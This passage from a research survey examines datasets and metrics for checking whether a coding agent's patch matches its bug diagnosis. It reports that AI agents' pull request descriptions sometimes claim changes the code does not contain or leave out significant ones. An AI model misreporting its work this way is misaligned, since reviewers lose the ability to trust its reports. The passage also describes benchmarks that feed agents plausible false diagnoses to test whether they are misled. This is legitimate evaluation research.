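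It is less clear whether the injected bugs resemble real ones. Experts looked at 100 of them mixed with 100 bugs from another collection, DebugBench, and guessed which had occurred naturally. They were right 55% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. But *Precise Debugging Benchmark* itself describes DebugBench as synthetic, so the experts were probably comparing two kinds of artificial bug.

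### Faulty lines marked in real bugs

The alternative is to have people mark the faulty lines behind real bugs. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 120 bugs in 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. The bugs come from public issue reports on widely used software such as Kafka, Kubernetes and ZooKeeper.

Three annotators independently examined each report, the developer fix and the affected code. They marked the smallest part of the original code that contained the fault, and recorded its file, function, and first and last lines. They left out tests, cleanup and extra safety checks that the developers added along with the fix, unless these were needed to explain the failure. After the annotators settled their differences, the final labels contained 219 blocks of code with a median length of four lines, and 55 of the 120 bugs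 needed more than one block.

Only 51 bugs still have the separate labels from before the discussion. For those bugs, Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92 for files and 0.87 for functions. For blocks, the average F1 between annotators was 0.85, with a tolerance of five lines. These figures are high, but the annotators all worked from the same fix, which shows which files the developers changed. In DBGBench, where participants had to find the cause without seeing a fix, agreement dropped quickly after the first location.

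The exact lines of a fault are harder to determine than the files. In the bug ZooKeeper-2845, a server keeps its in-memory database when it shuts down and restarts, and can end up with data that the other servers lack. Jiang and colleagues print two versions of the label. One marks lines 555–558 of the function `shutdown`, and the other marks lines 528–562 of the same function and six lines in another file. Of the 41 lines marked in either version, only four appear in both.

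Jiang and colleagues gave each agent the issue report, any attached logs and the code from before the fix, and asked it to name the faulty blocks and explain the cause of the bug. The agents did not have to repair it. *Coverage* is the share of labelled places that an agent named, and *block precision* is the share of the blocks it named that were labelled. The last column gives the share of labelled functions that the agent mentioned in its written explanation. All the agents below used mini-swe-agent, and all values are percentages averaged over three attempts per bug.

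| Model | File coverage | Function coverage | Line coverage | Block coverage | Block precision | Functions mentioned in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 59.8 | 58.2 | 72.6 | 46.0 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5 | 61.8 | 58.9 | 71.8 | 49.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 37.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7 | 44.4 | 40.7 | 50.8 | 54.5 | 59.7 |
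| o4-mini | 64.2 | 36.3 | 31.3 | 42.1 | 37.3 | 50.7 |

Even the best agents find the right file much more often than the right lines. They also name many blocks the annotators did not mark. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.3 blocks per diagnosis, while the labels average 1.8 per bug.

The last column shows that a location-overlap metric can score the same diagnosis differently depending on whether it takes locations from the explanation or from a formal list. GPT-6 Astra's explanations mentioned 83% of the labelled functions, but its formal list of faulty blocks covered only 60%. The explanations probably give too many locations, since they may mention a function without blaming it.

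### Location overlap on a small example

These coverage scores compare a diagnosis with a label. A consistency metric has to compare the diagnosis with the patch. If *D* is the set of places the diagnosis blames and *P* is the set of places the patch edits, then

overlap = |*D* ∩ *P*| / |*D* ∪ *P*|

The simple version described earlier divides the number of shared places by the total number of places, which can be files, functions or lines. Two one-sided versions are also useful. |*D* ∩ *P*| / |*D*| falls when the patch leaves a place in the diagnosis unchanged, and |*D* ∩ *P*| / |*P*| falls when the patch edits a place outside the diagnosis.

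Here is the web shop's code again, with line numbers. Both functions are in one file.

```python
1  def load_profile(user_id):
2      return cache.get(user_id)
3
4  def greeting(user_id):
5      profile = load_profile(user_id)
6      return "Hello, " + profile.name
```

Suppose an agent blames line 2, saying that `load_profile` checks only the cache, so the program never fetches uncached users from the database. The table compares this diagnosis with four possible patches.

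| Patch | Lines edited | File overlap | Function overlap | Line overlap | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `load_profile` reads the database when the cache has no record | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Matched |
| `load_profile` returns a profile with a blank name when the cache has no record | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Mismatched |
| `greeting` reads the database when `load_profile` returns `None` | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Matched |
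| `load_profile` reads the database, and `greeting` says "Welcome" instead of "Hello" | 2, 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Mismatched |

The second patch treats only the symptom, but it is inside the blamed function and its overlap is perfect. The third patch is a sound fix. It adds the missing database lookup in the caller, and only `greeting` needs that lookup, but the patch's function and line overlap are both zero.

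No cut-off labels all four patches correctly. Any cut-off that flags the second patch also flags the first, which has the same score, and one lenient enough to accept the third accepts every patch. File overlap can't distinguish the patches either, because the whole program is in one file. It's a weak test in larger programs too. In the 12 unsolved tasks where agents reached the right file, they usually patched the symptom.

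The label for the third patch depends on how strictly the annotators read the diagnosis. The patch matches if the diagnosis only requires a database lookup, but some annotators might read it as requiring a change to `load_profile` itself. A dataset needs a written rule for such cases, because location-overlap metrics are most likely to raise false alarms on these pairs.

Jiang and colleagues examined 20 diagnoses by GPT-5.4 that covered none of the labelled blocks. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete. The other four explained the failure correctly but pointed to a different place where a developer could reasonably have intervened.

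In a larger check, two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed 178 labelled blocks that agents had missed. The agents had in fact located the fault for an estimated 4.5% of missed blocks, counting only cases where both reviewers agreed, or 16.3% going by GPT-6 Astra's verdicts alone. This result is less certain than the smaller check's because the reviewers' kappa was only 0.36 and no person labelled these cases, so the true rate could be well above 4.5%. Both checks also compare a diagnosis with a label, so they don't measure how often an agent patches code that it didn't diagnose as faulty.

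### Diagnoses that help without naming the faulty line

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* suggests that location is not the most important part of a diagnosis for repair. Agents repaired more bugs when they had cause chains, even though about half of the chains in a hand-checked sample had no cause near the fault.

FORECAST builds each chain without a language model. It runs the failing tests and related passing tests, and records which conditions held, what values variables had, where the code used them and which functions it called. For each function, it looks for the observation that best separates the failing runs from the passing ones. It keeps up to ten of these, in the order they occurred, and adds them to the agent's issue description. The chain shows how the failing run differed, but doesn't prove that any step caused the next.

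The study illustrates this with a small calculator whose subtraction method adds instead. The fault is on line 19 of the file `arithmetic.py`. The chain for this bug has four steps:

1. A condition on line 66 of `parse.py` is false.
2. A function returns a value on line 69 of `parse.py`.
3. The multiplication method calls the subtraction method, which happened in no passing run.
4. The program uses a value on line 24 of `arithmetic.py` that it had set on line 8.

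FORECAST omits line 19 because the passing test `1 - 0` also runs it and gets the right answer by luck. If an agent reads this chain and corrects line 19, the file overlap between the chain and the patch is 1/2 and the line overlap is 0, even though the chain's third step leads directly to the faulty method.

The researchers tested the chains on 300 real Python issues with five agents and two models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents resolved 48.5% of the issues without the chains and 70.9% with them. With Qwen3.5, the shares were 31.2% and 56.1%. Part of the gain could come from indirect access to the developers' tests, because FORECAST derives its chains from them and three of the agents normally see only the issue description. That can't explain all of the gain, because RepairAgent already runs the same tests and improved more than any other agent.

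Two further experiments changed the chain the agents received. Agents given a chain from a different bug in the same project did about as well as agents given no chain, so the chain's content mattered, not just the presence of a plausible-looking diagnosis. Agents given only the chain's locations, without the conditions, values and data flow, lost most of the gain.

A location-overlap metric likewise keeps the locations in a diagnosis and discards what the diagnosis says about them. In this study, the discarded part provided most of the benefit, so low overlap is weak evidence that an agent ignored a diagnosis. The study can't show how often overlap gives the wrong label, because the chains list observations rather than identify specific code as the cause, and nobody labelled whether each patch followed its chain.

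A small experiment by Jiang and colleagues appears to support the opposite conclusion. For each of six bugs, they gave a repair agent either no diagnosis, a diagnosis that covered none of the labelled code, or one that covered all of it. Each condition had 18 attempts in total. The agent edited a labelled block in 2 attempts with no diagnosis, in none with the diagnosis that covered no labelled code, and in 9 with the one that covered all of it.

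The two results are compatible if a diagnosis's account of the failure matters more than the location it gives. FORECAST's chains describe events that did occur in the failing run, even if far from the fault. Of the 20 zero-coverage diagnoses that Jiang and colleagues examined, nine were wrong about the cause and seven explained it incompletely. The six-bug experiment also measured only where the agent edited, not whether it repaired the bug, so it would have counted a sound fix elsewhere as a miss.

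### Scoring the place and the change separately

A patch can fail because it edits the wrong place or makes the wrong change in the right place. Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, describe a way to separate these two errors. In one of their tasks, a language model corrects faulty figures for the number of trips between places in a simulated road network. In the other, it corrects faulty records in a database. Neither task involves program code.

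In both tasks, the researchers inject a numerical fault, such as halving certain values, so they know which records it affected and which change reverses it. The model sees only summaries, such as traffic counts or totals, and must choose which records to edit and how. Ye and Hu then run four repairs from the same faulty state: the model's records with the model's change, the model's records with the correct change, the correct records with the model's change, and the correct records with the correct change. They score each one by its recovery rate,

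*R* = (*J*₀ − *J*) / (*J*₀ − *J*\*)

where *J*₀ is the error before the repair, *J* is the error after it, and *J*\* is the error after the fully correct repair. A score of 1 equals the correct repair, 0 means no improvement and a negative score means the repair did harm.

An invented example shows why all four are needed. A fault halves ten records from 100 to 50. The model selects 30 records, including the ten faulty ones, and multiplies each by 1.2. If the 20 healthy records also hold 100 and the error is the sum of squared differences, the recovery rates are:

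| | Model's change (× 1.2) | Correct change (× 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's 30 records | 0.04 | −7.00 |
| The 10 faulty records | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Correcting only the change makes the repair much worse, because it doubles 20 healthy records. The model's change was too small, which limited the damage from its poor choice of records.

This also happened in the experiments on the database task, where substituting the correct change made 17 of 108 repairs worse. All 17 had selected healthy records. The traffic task had the opposite problem, in which a poor choice of records hid a useful change. For repairs that covered few of the affected records, applying the model's change to the correct records achieved 79.4% of the possible improvement. Keeping the model's records and searching for the best size of change achieved only 43.7%.

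Annotators could make a similar separation when they label diagnosis–fix pairs by recording whether the patch edits the location given in the diagnosis and, separately, whether it makes the change that the diagnosis calls for. In the web shop, the blank-name patch would satisfy only the first label, and the lookup in `greeting` would satisfy only the second. Location overlap measures only the first, so it could then be tested against that label alone.

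The replacement experiment would be hard to repeat on code. Multiplying by 1.2 makes sense for any record in a table, but an edit written for one function usually makes no sense in another. The nearest equivalent is the recall score in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, which combines one of the model's repairs with recorded fixes for the other bugs. It swaps whole repairs and does not separate the location of a repair from the change made there.

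### Adding a written diagnosis

An injected bug has a known location and fix, but the pipeline in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* does not record a written explanation of the cause. Someone would have to write one to test a consistency metric on these bugs, and the stored edit and defect category would help. For the calculator bug, the edit shows that a plus sign replaced a minus sign, so a short description of the cause can be taken almost directly from it. Annotators would still need to check the description, because the category records the type of defect requested from the model, and the model may have produced a different one.

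Programs with several injected bugs could supply both matched and mismatched pairs. A description of one bug can be paired with its own fix for a match, or with the fix for another bug for a mismatch, without anyone altering the text. Since the two bugs can be a few lines apart in the same function, both pairs would often have perfect file and function overlap, so the dataset would test whether a metric can do more than compare locations. But a patch that repairs a different bug is probably a more obvious error than most of the mismatches agents produce.

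Jiang and colleagues collected real bugs and released the records of all 6,120 scored attempts to diagnose them. Each record lists the blocks that the agent blamed. The required format also asks agents to explain the diagnosis in their own words and has an optional field for a sketch of a patch, which the scoring ignores. Where an agent filled in this field, the record contains both its stated cause and its proposed fix, so annotators could label whether they match. There may be few such records, because the instructions told agents to diagnose the bug and not to fix it.

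## Mismatches made by altering a true description

Bug injection alters correct code, but researchers can also create a mismatch by altering the description and leaving the code unchanged. They take a description that fits its code change, alter it so that it no longer fits, and pair each version with the change, which gives one matched pair and one mismatched pair. A language model can do the rewriting, so the method takes little manual work, and each mismatch comes with a record of what is wrong with it.

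Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) altered accurate commit messages on a large scale to create the mismatches in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and its message describes what changed and sometimes why. The labels record whether each message fits its change. They are close to diagnosis–fix labels, but a commit message mainly describes a change, while a diagnosis explains a failure.

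### How CodeFuse-CommitEval makes its pairs

The commits come from ApacheCM, a collection drawn from Apache open-source projects in several programming languages. Its filters remove poor messages but don't check whether a message fits its code. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for the next three steps:

1. For each of 50,000 randomly chosen commits, Claude selected one of seven alterations that suited the message and rewrote the message accordingly. If several suited it, Claude chose the one it had used least.
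2. To validate the originals, Claude wrote a new message from the code change alone. The original stayed in the set only if it meant the same as the new message.
3. To validate the altered messages, Claude again wrote a new message from the code. The altered version stayed only if the new message agreed with the original and disagreed with the altered one.

The examples below are invented. They alter the message of a web shop commit, "accounts: add database lookup and cache-miss logging to `load_profile` in `profiles.py`, so that greetings show names".

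| Alteration | Example | Written | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | `load_profile` becomes `save_profile` | 1,103 | 381 |
| File name | `profiles.py` becomes `sessions.py` | 668 | 189 |
| Component | "accounts" becomes "payments" | 11,717 | 5,242 |
| Operation | "add" becomes "remove" | 12,560 | 6,856 |
| Purpose | "so that greetings show names" becomes "to save memory" | 8,061 | 2,983 |
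| Missing feature | The message omits the database lookup | 461 | 176 |
| Added feature | The message also claims a new retry after a timeout | 15,379 | 4,140 |

Validation removed 60% of the altered messages and 36% of the originals. The final set has 52,127 pairs, of which 32,160 (62%) are consistent and 19,967 (38%) inconsistent.

### How well six models detected the alterations

Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave each pair to six open models from 2024 and 2025, asked five times whether the message fitted the change, and took the majority answer. They report averages of 85.95% recall and 63.8% specificity, and conclude that the models recognise inconsistent commits more reliably than consistent ones.

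These two figures appear to be swapped. The paper also reports the share of each type of alteration that each model caught. Averaging these shares for gpt-oss-20B, weighted by the number of pairs of each type, shows that it caught 79.92% of the inconsistent commits, which is exactly its published specificity. The published accuracy also fits only if the two columns are swapped. If they are, the models caught 63.8% of the mismatches on average and left 85.95% of the consistent commits unflagged, so the paper's conclusion should be reversed. The table below uses the corrected columns, with precision recalculated. The swap does not change MCC.

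| Model | Recall | Specificity | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

Llama's main weakness is that it accepts almost every commit as consistent, although the paper describes it as raising too many false alarms. All six models missed the same 1,272 inconsistent commits and wrongly flagged the same 235 consistent ones.

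Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried three variations of the prompt. The few-shot prompt added one consistent and one inconsistent example, the step-by-step prompt told the model to reason as a code reviewer would, and the extended context included 20 lines of code around each change. The table gives averages over the six models, again with the corrected columns.

| Prompt | Recall | Specificity | MCC | Output tokens |
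|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 267 |
| Few-shot | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 244 |
| Step-by-step | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 555 |
| Extended context | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 278 |

The few-shot prompt raised every model's MCC, but five of the six caught fewer mismatches with it. Its example of an inconsistent message is blatant, pairing a message about a new sorting algorithm with code that only makes a text comparison ignore case. This may have led the models to accept smaller discrepancies. In one commit, the message says a parent is added to `renderObject`, but the code adds it to `domObject`. With the few-shot prompt, every model accepted the message. With the basic prompt, Kimi caught the error but also gave a second reason that was wrong.

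The step-by-step prompt had higher average recall only because of Llama, whose recall rose from 0.22 to 0.70 while its specificity fell from 0.88 to 0.54. Without Llama, average recall fell from 0.72 to 0.70. Extended context also lowered recall for every model except Llama.

The type of alteration mattered more than the prompt. The following shares are for the basic prompt.

| Alteration | Average of six models | gpt-oss-20B | Kimi-K2-Instruct |
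|---|---|---|---|
| File name | 73% | 90% | 91% |
| Component | 69% | 88% | 92% |
| Added feature | 66% | 96% | 94% |
| Operation | 66% | 75% | 82% |
| Missing feature | 64% | 81% | 85% |
| Function name | 61% | 83% | 82% |
| Purpose | 47% | 52% | 67% |

A model can find a wrong file name by comparing two strings, but the code may not show that a stated purpose is wrong. In a commit to the database Apache Doris, the developers deleted a debugging hook that could make a function report zero bytes. The altered commit message gave the purpose as more accurate byte counts for better monitoring, but the real purpose was to fix a bug that the hook could cause elsewhere. No prompt led to a correct verdict, though the false purpose is a reasonable guess from the code change alone. Diagnoses mostly explain why code fails, so a metric for them will often require this harder kind of comparison, and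 its input should include the bug report and the surrounding code as well as the patch.

### Altering the diagnosis of a real bug

The same method can produce false diagnoses. *DebugRepair* (2026) describes Chart-24, a Defects4J bug in a charting library. The bug is in a function that converts a number into a shade of grey, shown here in simplified form.

```java
v = limit(value, lowerBound, upperBound);
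g = (int) ((value - lowerBound) / (upperBound - lowerBound) * 255);
return new Color(g, g, g);
```

The first line limits the number to the permitted range and stores the result in `v`, but the second line uses the original `value`. With a range of 0 to 1, an input of −0.5 gives an invalid shade of −127, and the program crashes. The fix replaces `value` with `v` in the second line.

The altered diagnoses below are illustrations, not items from a published dataset. The last column gives the overlap between the functions each diagnosis identifies as faulty and `getPaint`, the only function the fix edits.

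| Alteration | Diagnosis | Function overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | `getPaint` computes the shade from `value` instead of `v`, so inputs outside the range give an illegal colour. | 1 |
| Location | The function that calls `getPaint` computes the shade from the wrong variable. | 0 |
| Mechanism | `getPaint` uses the right variable but multiplies it by too large a number. | 1 |
| Triggering condition | `getPaint` computes the shade from `value`, which gives an illegal colour when the input equals the upper limit. | 1 |
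| Scope | `getPaint` and the function that draws the legend both use the wrong variable. | 0.5 |
| Exchange with another bug | The function returns stored text without checking whether it is null (JacksonCore-8). | 0 |

Location overlap can't detect the altered mechanism or the altered condition. The altered condition is also hard to label. The fix makes the change that the first half of the diagnosis calls for, but it doesn't address the failure described because it changes nothing for an input at the upper limit. Annotators need a rule for diagnoses that state the right error but the wrong circumstances.

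The fix is the same in every row and passes its tests, so a test-based metric would have zero recall on such a set.

A more general problem is that each original diagnosis is both true and matched, and each altered one is both false and mismatched. A metric could therefore get a perfect score by checking only whether the diagnosis is true and ignoring the patch. In the web shop table, the method fills only the upper left and lower right cells.

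Damaging the fix instead of the diagnosis would fill the upper right cell, a true diagnosis with a patch that departs from it. *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (2024) does this with function descriptions, making small changes to the code and asking a model whether the description still fits. The lower left cell requires patches that follow a false diagnosis, which agents often write when someone misleads them.

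### Published sets of false diagnoses

Three published datasets give models false diagnoses or misleading hints about bugs. They test whether a model resists bad advice, so their labels describe the model's response, but each also contains material for building matched and mismatched diagnosis–fix pairs.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a ready-made set. For each of 538 short buggy Python programs, it has a correct diagnosis and a plausible one that gives the wrong location, both written by people. The programs come from RunBugRun, a dataset that includes a correct version of each. Pairing both diagnoses with the change from the buggy version to the correct one would give 538 probable matches and 538 probable mismatches, once someone had checked that the change fixes the fault described in the correct diagnosis.

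Jaiswal and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether each false diagnosis identified the real cause. The models usually rejected the false diagnosis, but they repaired fewer bugs when given it as an instruction than when given the correct one. The rejections are weak evidence of skill because the test included no correct diagnoses, so it could not measure specificity.

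In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the false diagnoses. They chose SWE-bench Verified tasks that at least three of five models had solved, and gave OpenAI's o4-mini the issue, any hints and the developer fix. They asked it for two or three professional-sounding sentences that stayed close to the relevant code but gave the wrong cause. They added this text to the issue, ran an agent until it was ready to act, and asked other models for the next step. A language-model judge rated 20% to 49% of each model's steps as fully misled, excluding one model whose evaluation was incomplete.

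The case that inspired this test shows how a false diagnosis can lead to a matched patch. A scoring function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored the requested labels and averaged over all of them, but a user reported that it gave wrong averages whenever the requested labels included 0. An agent accepted the user's account and added a special case for label 0. Its patch is wrong but follows the diagnosis, so the pair belongs in the lower left cell.

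*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and let them finish their patches. Gemini 3.5 Flash read the issue and the developer fix, explored the code and wrote a suggestion that pointed to a wrong file, change or cause. Many issues already contain the reporter's own theory, which could conflict with the false suggestion. For SWE-bench Verified, another model therefore separated the facts of each bug from the reporter's theory, and the suggestion replaced only the theory. The share of tasks solved fell from 90.0% to 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 80.5% to 64.0% for GPT-5.5.

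The failed runs probably include many patches that follow the false suggestion, but annotators would have to check each patch. Agents sometimes restated the suggestion as their own hypothesis, which makes the false diagnosis theirs. The successful runs may also contain mismatches. Even when Wu, Li and colleagues instructed agents to always follow the false suggestion, the agents solved 50.2% to 60.6% of the tasks. An agent that endorses a false cause and then submits a correct fix has either revised its diagnosis or submitted a fix that doesn't follow from it, and its final explanation would show which.

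### Clues in the wording

In CodeFuse-CommitEval, people wrote most or all of the consistent messages and Claude wrote all the inconsistent ones. A detector could learn to recognise Claude's style without using the code. In a set of altered diagnoses, it could also use length to identify the false ones if they all have two or three sentences while the true ones vary.

In a text-only baseline, researchers hide the code change and test whether the detector still does better than chance from the description alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues do not report such a test. Their six models were not trained on the set, so they probably gained little from its style, but a metric trained on these pairs might. Having the model that altered the descriptions also reword the originals, without changing their meaning, would remove much of the difference in style. Both versions of a description should also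 go into the same part of the data, either training or test, so that a detector can't memorise the original and reject any other description of the same change.

### Altered descriptions that are still true

An alteration can change a description's wording but leave its claim correct. Narrowing the Chart-24 diagnosis to inputs *below* the range would leave it true but incomplete. Software testers have the same difficulty because altered code sometimes behaves exactly like the original, and no program can detect every such case.

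Zhang, Liu and colleagues manually checked 100 altered messages of each type and found that 694 of the 700 were truly inconsistent. Four of the six errors came from altered operations; for example, "update some code" and "add and remove code" can describe the same change. An error rate of about 1% is low, but the sample contained only altered messages, so the reviewers knew which answer to expect. The check would be stronger if the sample included original messages and two people labeled each item independently.

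A Django example from *MIRAGE-Bench* suggests that diagnoses need more careful review. Django, a web framework, mishandled the data type `memoryview`, and the agent concluded that the function `make_bytes` had no code for it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues count this conclusion as a false belief taken from the altered diagnosis, because another function, `force_bytes`, already handled the type. But by their own account, `make_bytes` had no such code, and the agent's edit passed the data to `force_bytes`. The agent's reasoning appears sound, and the "false" diagnosis may have been at least partly true.

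### Originals that never fitted

The method also assumes that the original description matches its code. Claude's validation removed 17,840 of the 50,000 original commit messages. Some of these were probably accurate but worded differently, or gave a purpose that the code didn't reveal. The manual check did not cover the remaining originals, so the error rate among the consistent pairs is unknown. Reviewers could start with the 235 that all six models flagged.

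The validation may also make the set easier, because it keeps a pair only if Claude could reconstruct the original message from the code and distinguish it from the altered one. This favours pairs that a language model can judge, so scores on these pairs probably overstate how well models would do on unfiltered commits.

Bug reports are an even less reliable source of true diagnoses. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes another scikit-learn issue, in which the reporter suggested limiting certain thresholds when the inputs are probabilities. The developers used positive infinity instead. A dataset that automatically treated the reporter's suggestion as a match for the developer fix would mislabel this pair, so someone has to compare each original description with the fix before altering it.

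### Errors that agents don't make

A metric may detect artificial mismatches well and still miss the ones that occur in practice. Real errors usually stem from something in the code or the bug report. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) attributes 44% of the failures it classified to a wrong diagnosis. In one, a test was named `leftInputUnclosed()`, so the model wrongly blamed the line that closes the input and either deleted it or put a condition around it. Randomly swapping function names would rarely produce such a plausible mistake.

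The mix of errors can also be unrealistic. Altered components, altered operations and added features make up 81% of the mismatches in CodeFuse-CommitEval, while messages that omit a change make up less than 1%. Yet in the quantum repair study, 14 of 72 explanations left out something that the patch changed. CodeFuse-CommitEval contains only 176 omissions, so it provides little evidence of how well a metric would detect this common problem in a particular programming language or project.

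To check whether the alterations are too easy to detect, researchers can label a sample of natural mismatches, such as those in agents' own pull requests, and sort them by the types used for the altered pairs. They can then reweight the altered pairs to match the mix of types in the natural sample and run each metric on both sets. If a metric does well on the altered pairs but poorly on natural ones of the same type, the alterations are too easy to detect.

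## Mismatches found in agents' own pull requests and reports

Researchers need mismatches from agents' ordinary work to check whether altered descriptions resemble real errors. Pull requests and work reports both contain such mismatches. A *pull request* is a proposed set of code changes, with a title and description, that a project's maintainers review and may merge (accept). A *work report* is an agent's message to its user about what it has done. The labels on both mostly record whether the text describes the work accurately. This is close to asking whether a fix follows its diagnosis, but it covers much more than diagnoses.

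### Pull request descriptions compared with the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. The authors were five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers could not read every pull request, so they gave each one an automatic score:

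score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the pull request changes the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type part checks whether the description's wording fits the recorded task type, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counts as a mismatch. With these weights, a pull request that fails completely on one part and is perfect on the other two is flagged only if the failed part is file type, because it then scores 0.60 rather than 0.70.

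None of the three parts tests whether a statement about the code is true. Suppose an agent writes in the description of its web shop fix that `load_profile` now reads the database, but the patch makes `greeting` return a plain "Hello". The pair would probably score well because the description and the patch are both short and both concern a bug fix in Python code.

To choose the threshold, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They spread this sample across agents, task types and score ranges. Their agreement on the labels, measured by kappa, was 0.892. They then labelled another 374 pull requests that the score had flagged. They judged 432 of the 974 partially aligned or misaligned and sorted these into eight types, starting from a list GPT-5.2 had drafted. They don't report their agreement on the types.

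The most common type is "phantom changes", in which the description claims changes that the code does not contain. It accounts for 45.4% of all cases and 53.5% of those among bug fixes. In another 22.0% of all cases, the description leaves out significant changes. Such omissions make up less than 1% of the synthetic commit-message mismatches in CodeFuse-CommitEval. In a further 18.8% of all cases, the description is generic or placeholder text.

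### What the rate of 1.7% counts

The score flagged 406 of the 23,247 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate was 2.1% for bug fixes and ranged across agents from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. These are rates of flagging, although Gong and colleagues present them as rates of mismatch. The labelled sample shows how far the two differ.

The table gives the results on the 600 labelled pull requests, with "partially aligned" counted as aligned and only "misaligned" as a mismatch. The counts are calculated from the published rates, which imply 42 mismatches in the sample. The embedding method, explained below, compares the meaning of two texts.

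| Method | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | 23 | 8 | 19 | 550 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Embedding similarity | 33 | 365 | 9 | 193 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Flag only if both methods do | 19 | 6 | 23 | 552 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The automatic score missed 19 of the 42 mismatches, a recall of 0.55. Its recall on the whole collection is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately sampled many pull requests with low scores. About 5% of the sample is flagged, compared with 1.7% of the whole collection, so the sample overrepresents flagged mismatches relative to missed ones.

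Of the 569 unflagged pull requests in the sample, 19 (3.3%) were mismatches. If the same share held for all 22,841 unflagged pull requests, the score would have missed about 760 mismatches and found about 300. Recall would be 0.28, and the true rate of mismatch about 4.6%. This rough correction may go too far, since sampling by score range probably also overrepresented pull requests just above the threshold, where mismatches are likely to be more common. If recall really were 0.55, the rate would be about 2.4%. The true rate is therefore plausibly 2% to 5%, not counting partially aligned descriptions.

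Selection also affects the mix of mismatch types. Most of the 432 typed cases entered the dataset because the score had flagged them, and it flags descriptions that are too short or that mention files the agent never touched. This makes placeholder text and phantom changes easy to catch, but it is harder to catch a description that names the right file and gives the wrong mechanism. The dataset therefore probably contains too few mismatches of this kind, which matter most for a diagnosis.

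### Why flagged pull requests were rejected more often

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. For bug fixes, the figures were 17.7% and 73.6%. The association remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of code changed. They suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine reviewers' trust.

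Copilot accounts for much of the gap. It wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 8 of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for flagged pull requests and 83% for the others, a difference of 20 percentage points instead of 52. Among the other four agents, only Codex shows a statistically significant difference.

Many of Copilot's flagged pull requests may have been unfinished. Phantom changes make up 74.0% of its typed cases, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains changes and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer who closes an empty pull request is rejecting it because the work is missing, regardless of the description.

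Other studies of rejected pull requests support this caution. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejections and found visible technical failures in only 126 (35.7%). Another 110 had causes such as duplication or inactivity, and 117 had no discernible reason. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 17 rejected bug fixes (5.6%) to a reason it illustrates with the comment "this PR is not doing what it says". Reviewers sometimes reject a fix because it doesn't match its description, but acceptance is too indirect to replace a label.

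### High similarity alongside real mismatches

Two other studies of AIDev measured how similar descriptions are to code changes, but did not label any pairs. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They used CodeBERT, a model that turns text or code into an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity between description and code was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, and Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents' descriptions are "generally coherent" with their edits.

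Some descriptions could still be seriously mismatched, because rare cases barely change an average. If 2% of the descriptions scored 0.2 lower than the rest, the average would fall by only 0.004.

The study also left out the pull requests most likely to be mismatched. It covers only merged pull requests, but in Gong and colleagues' data, the score flagged 6.0% of rejected pull requests and 0.6% of merged ones. Ogenrwot and Businge also dropped agents' pull requests with no recorded code changes, which removed the clearest phantom changes.

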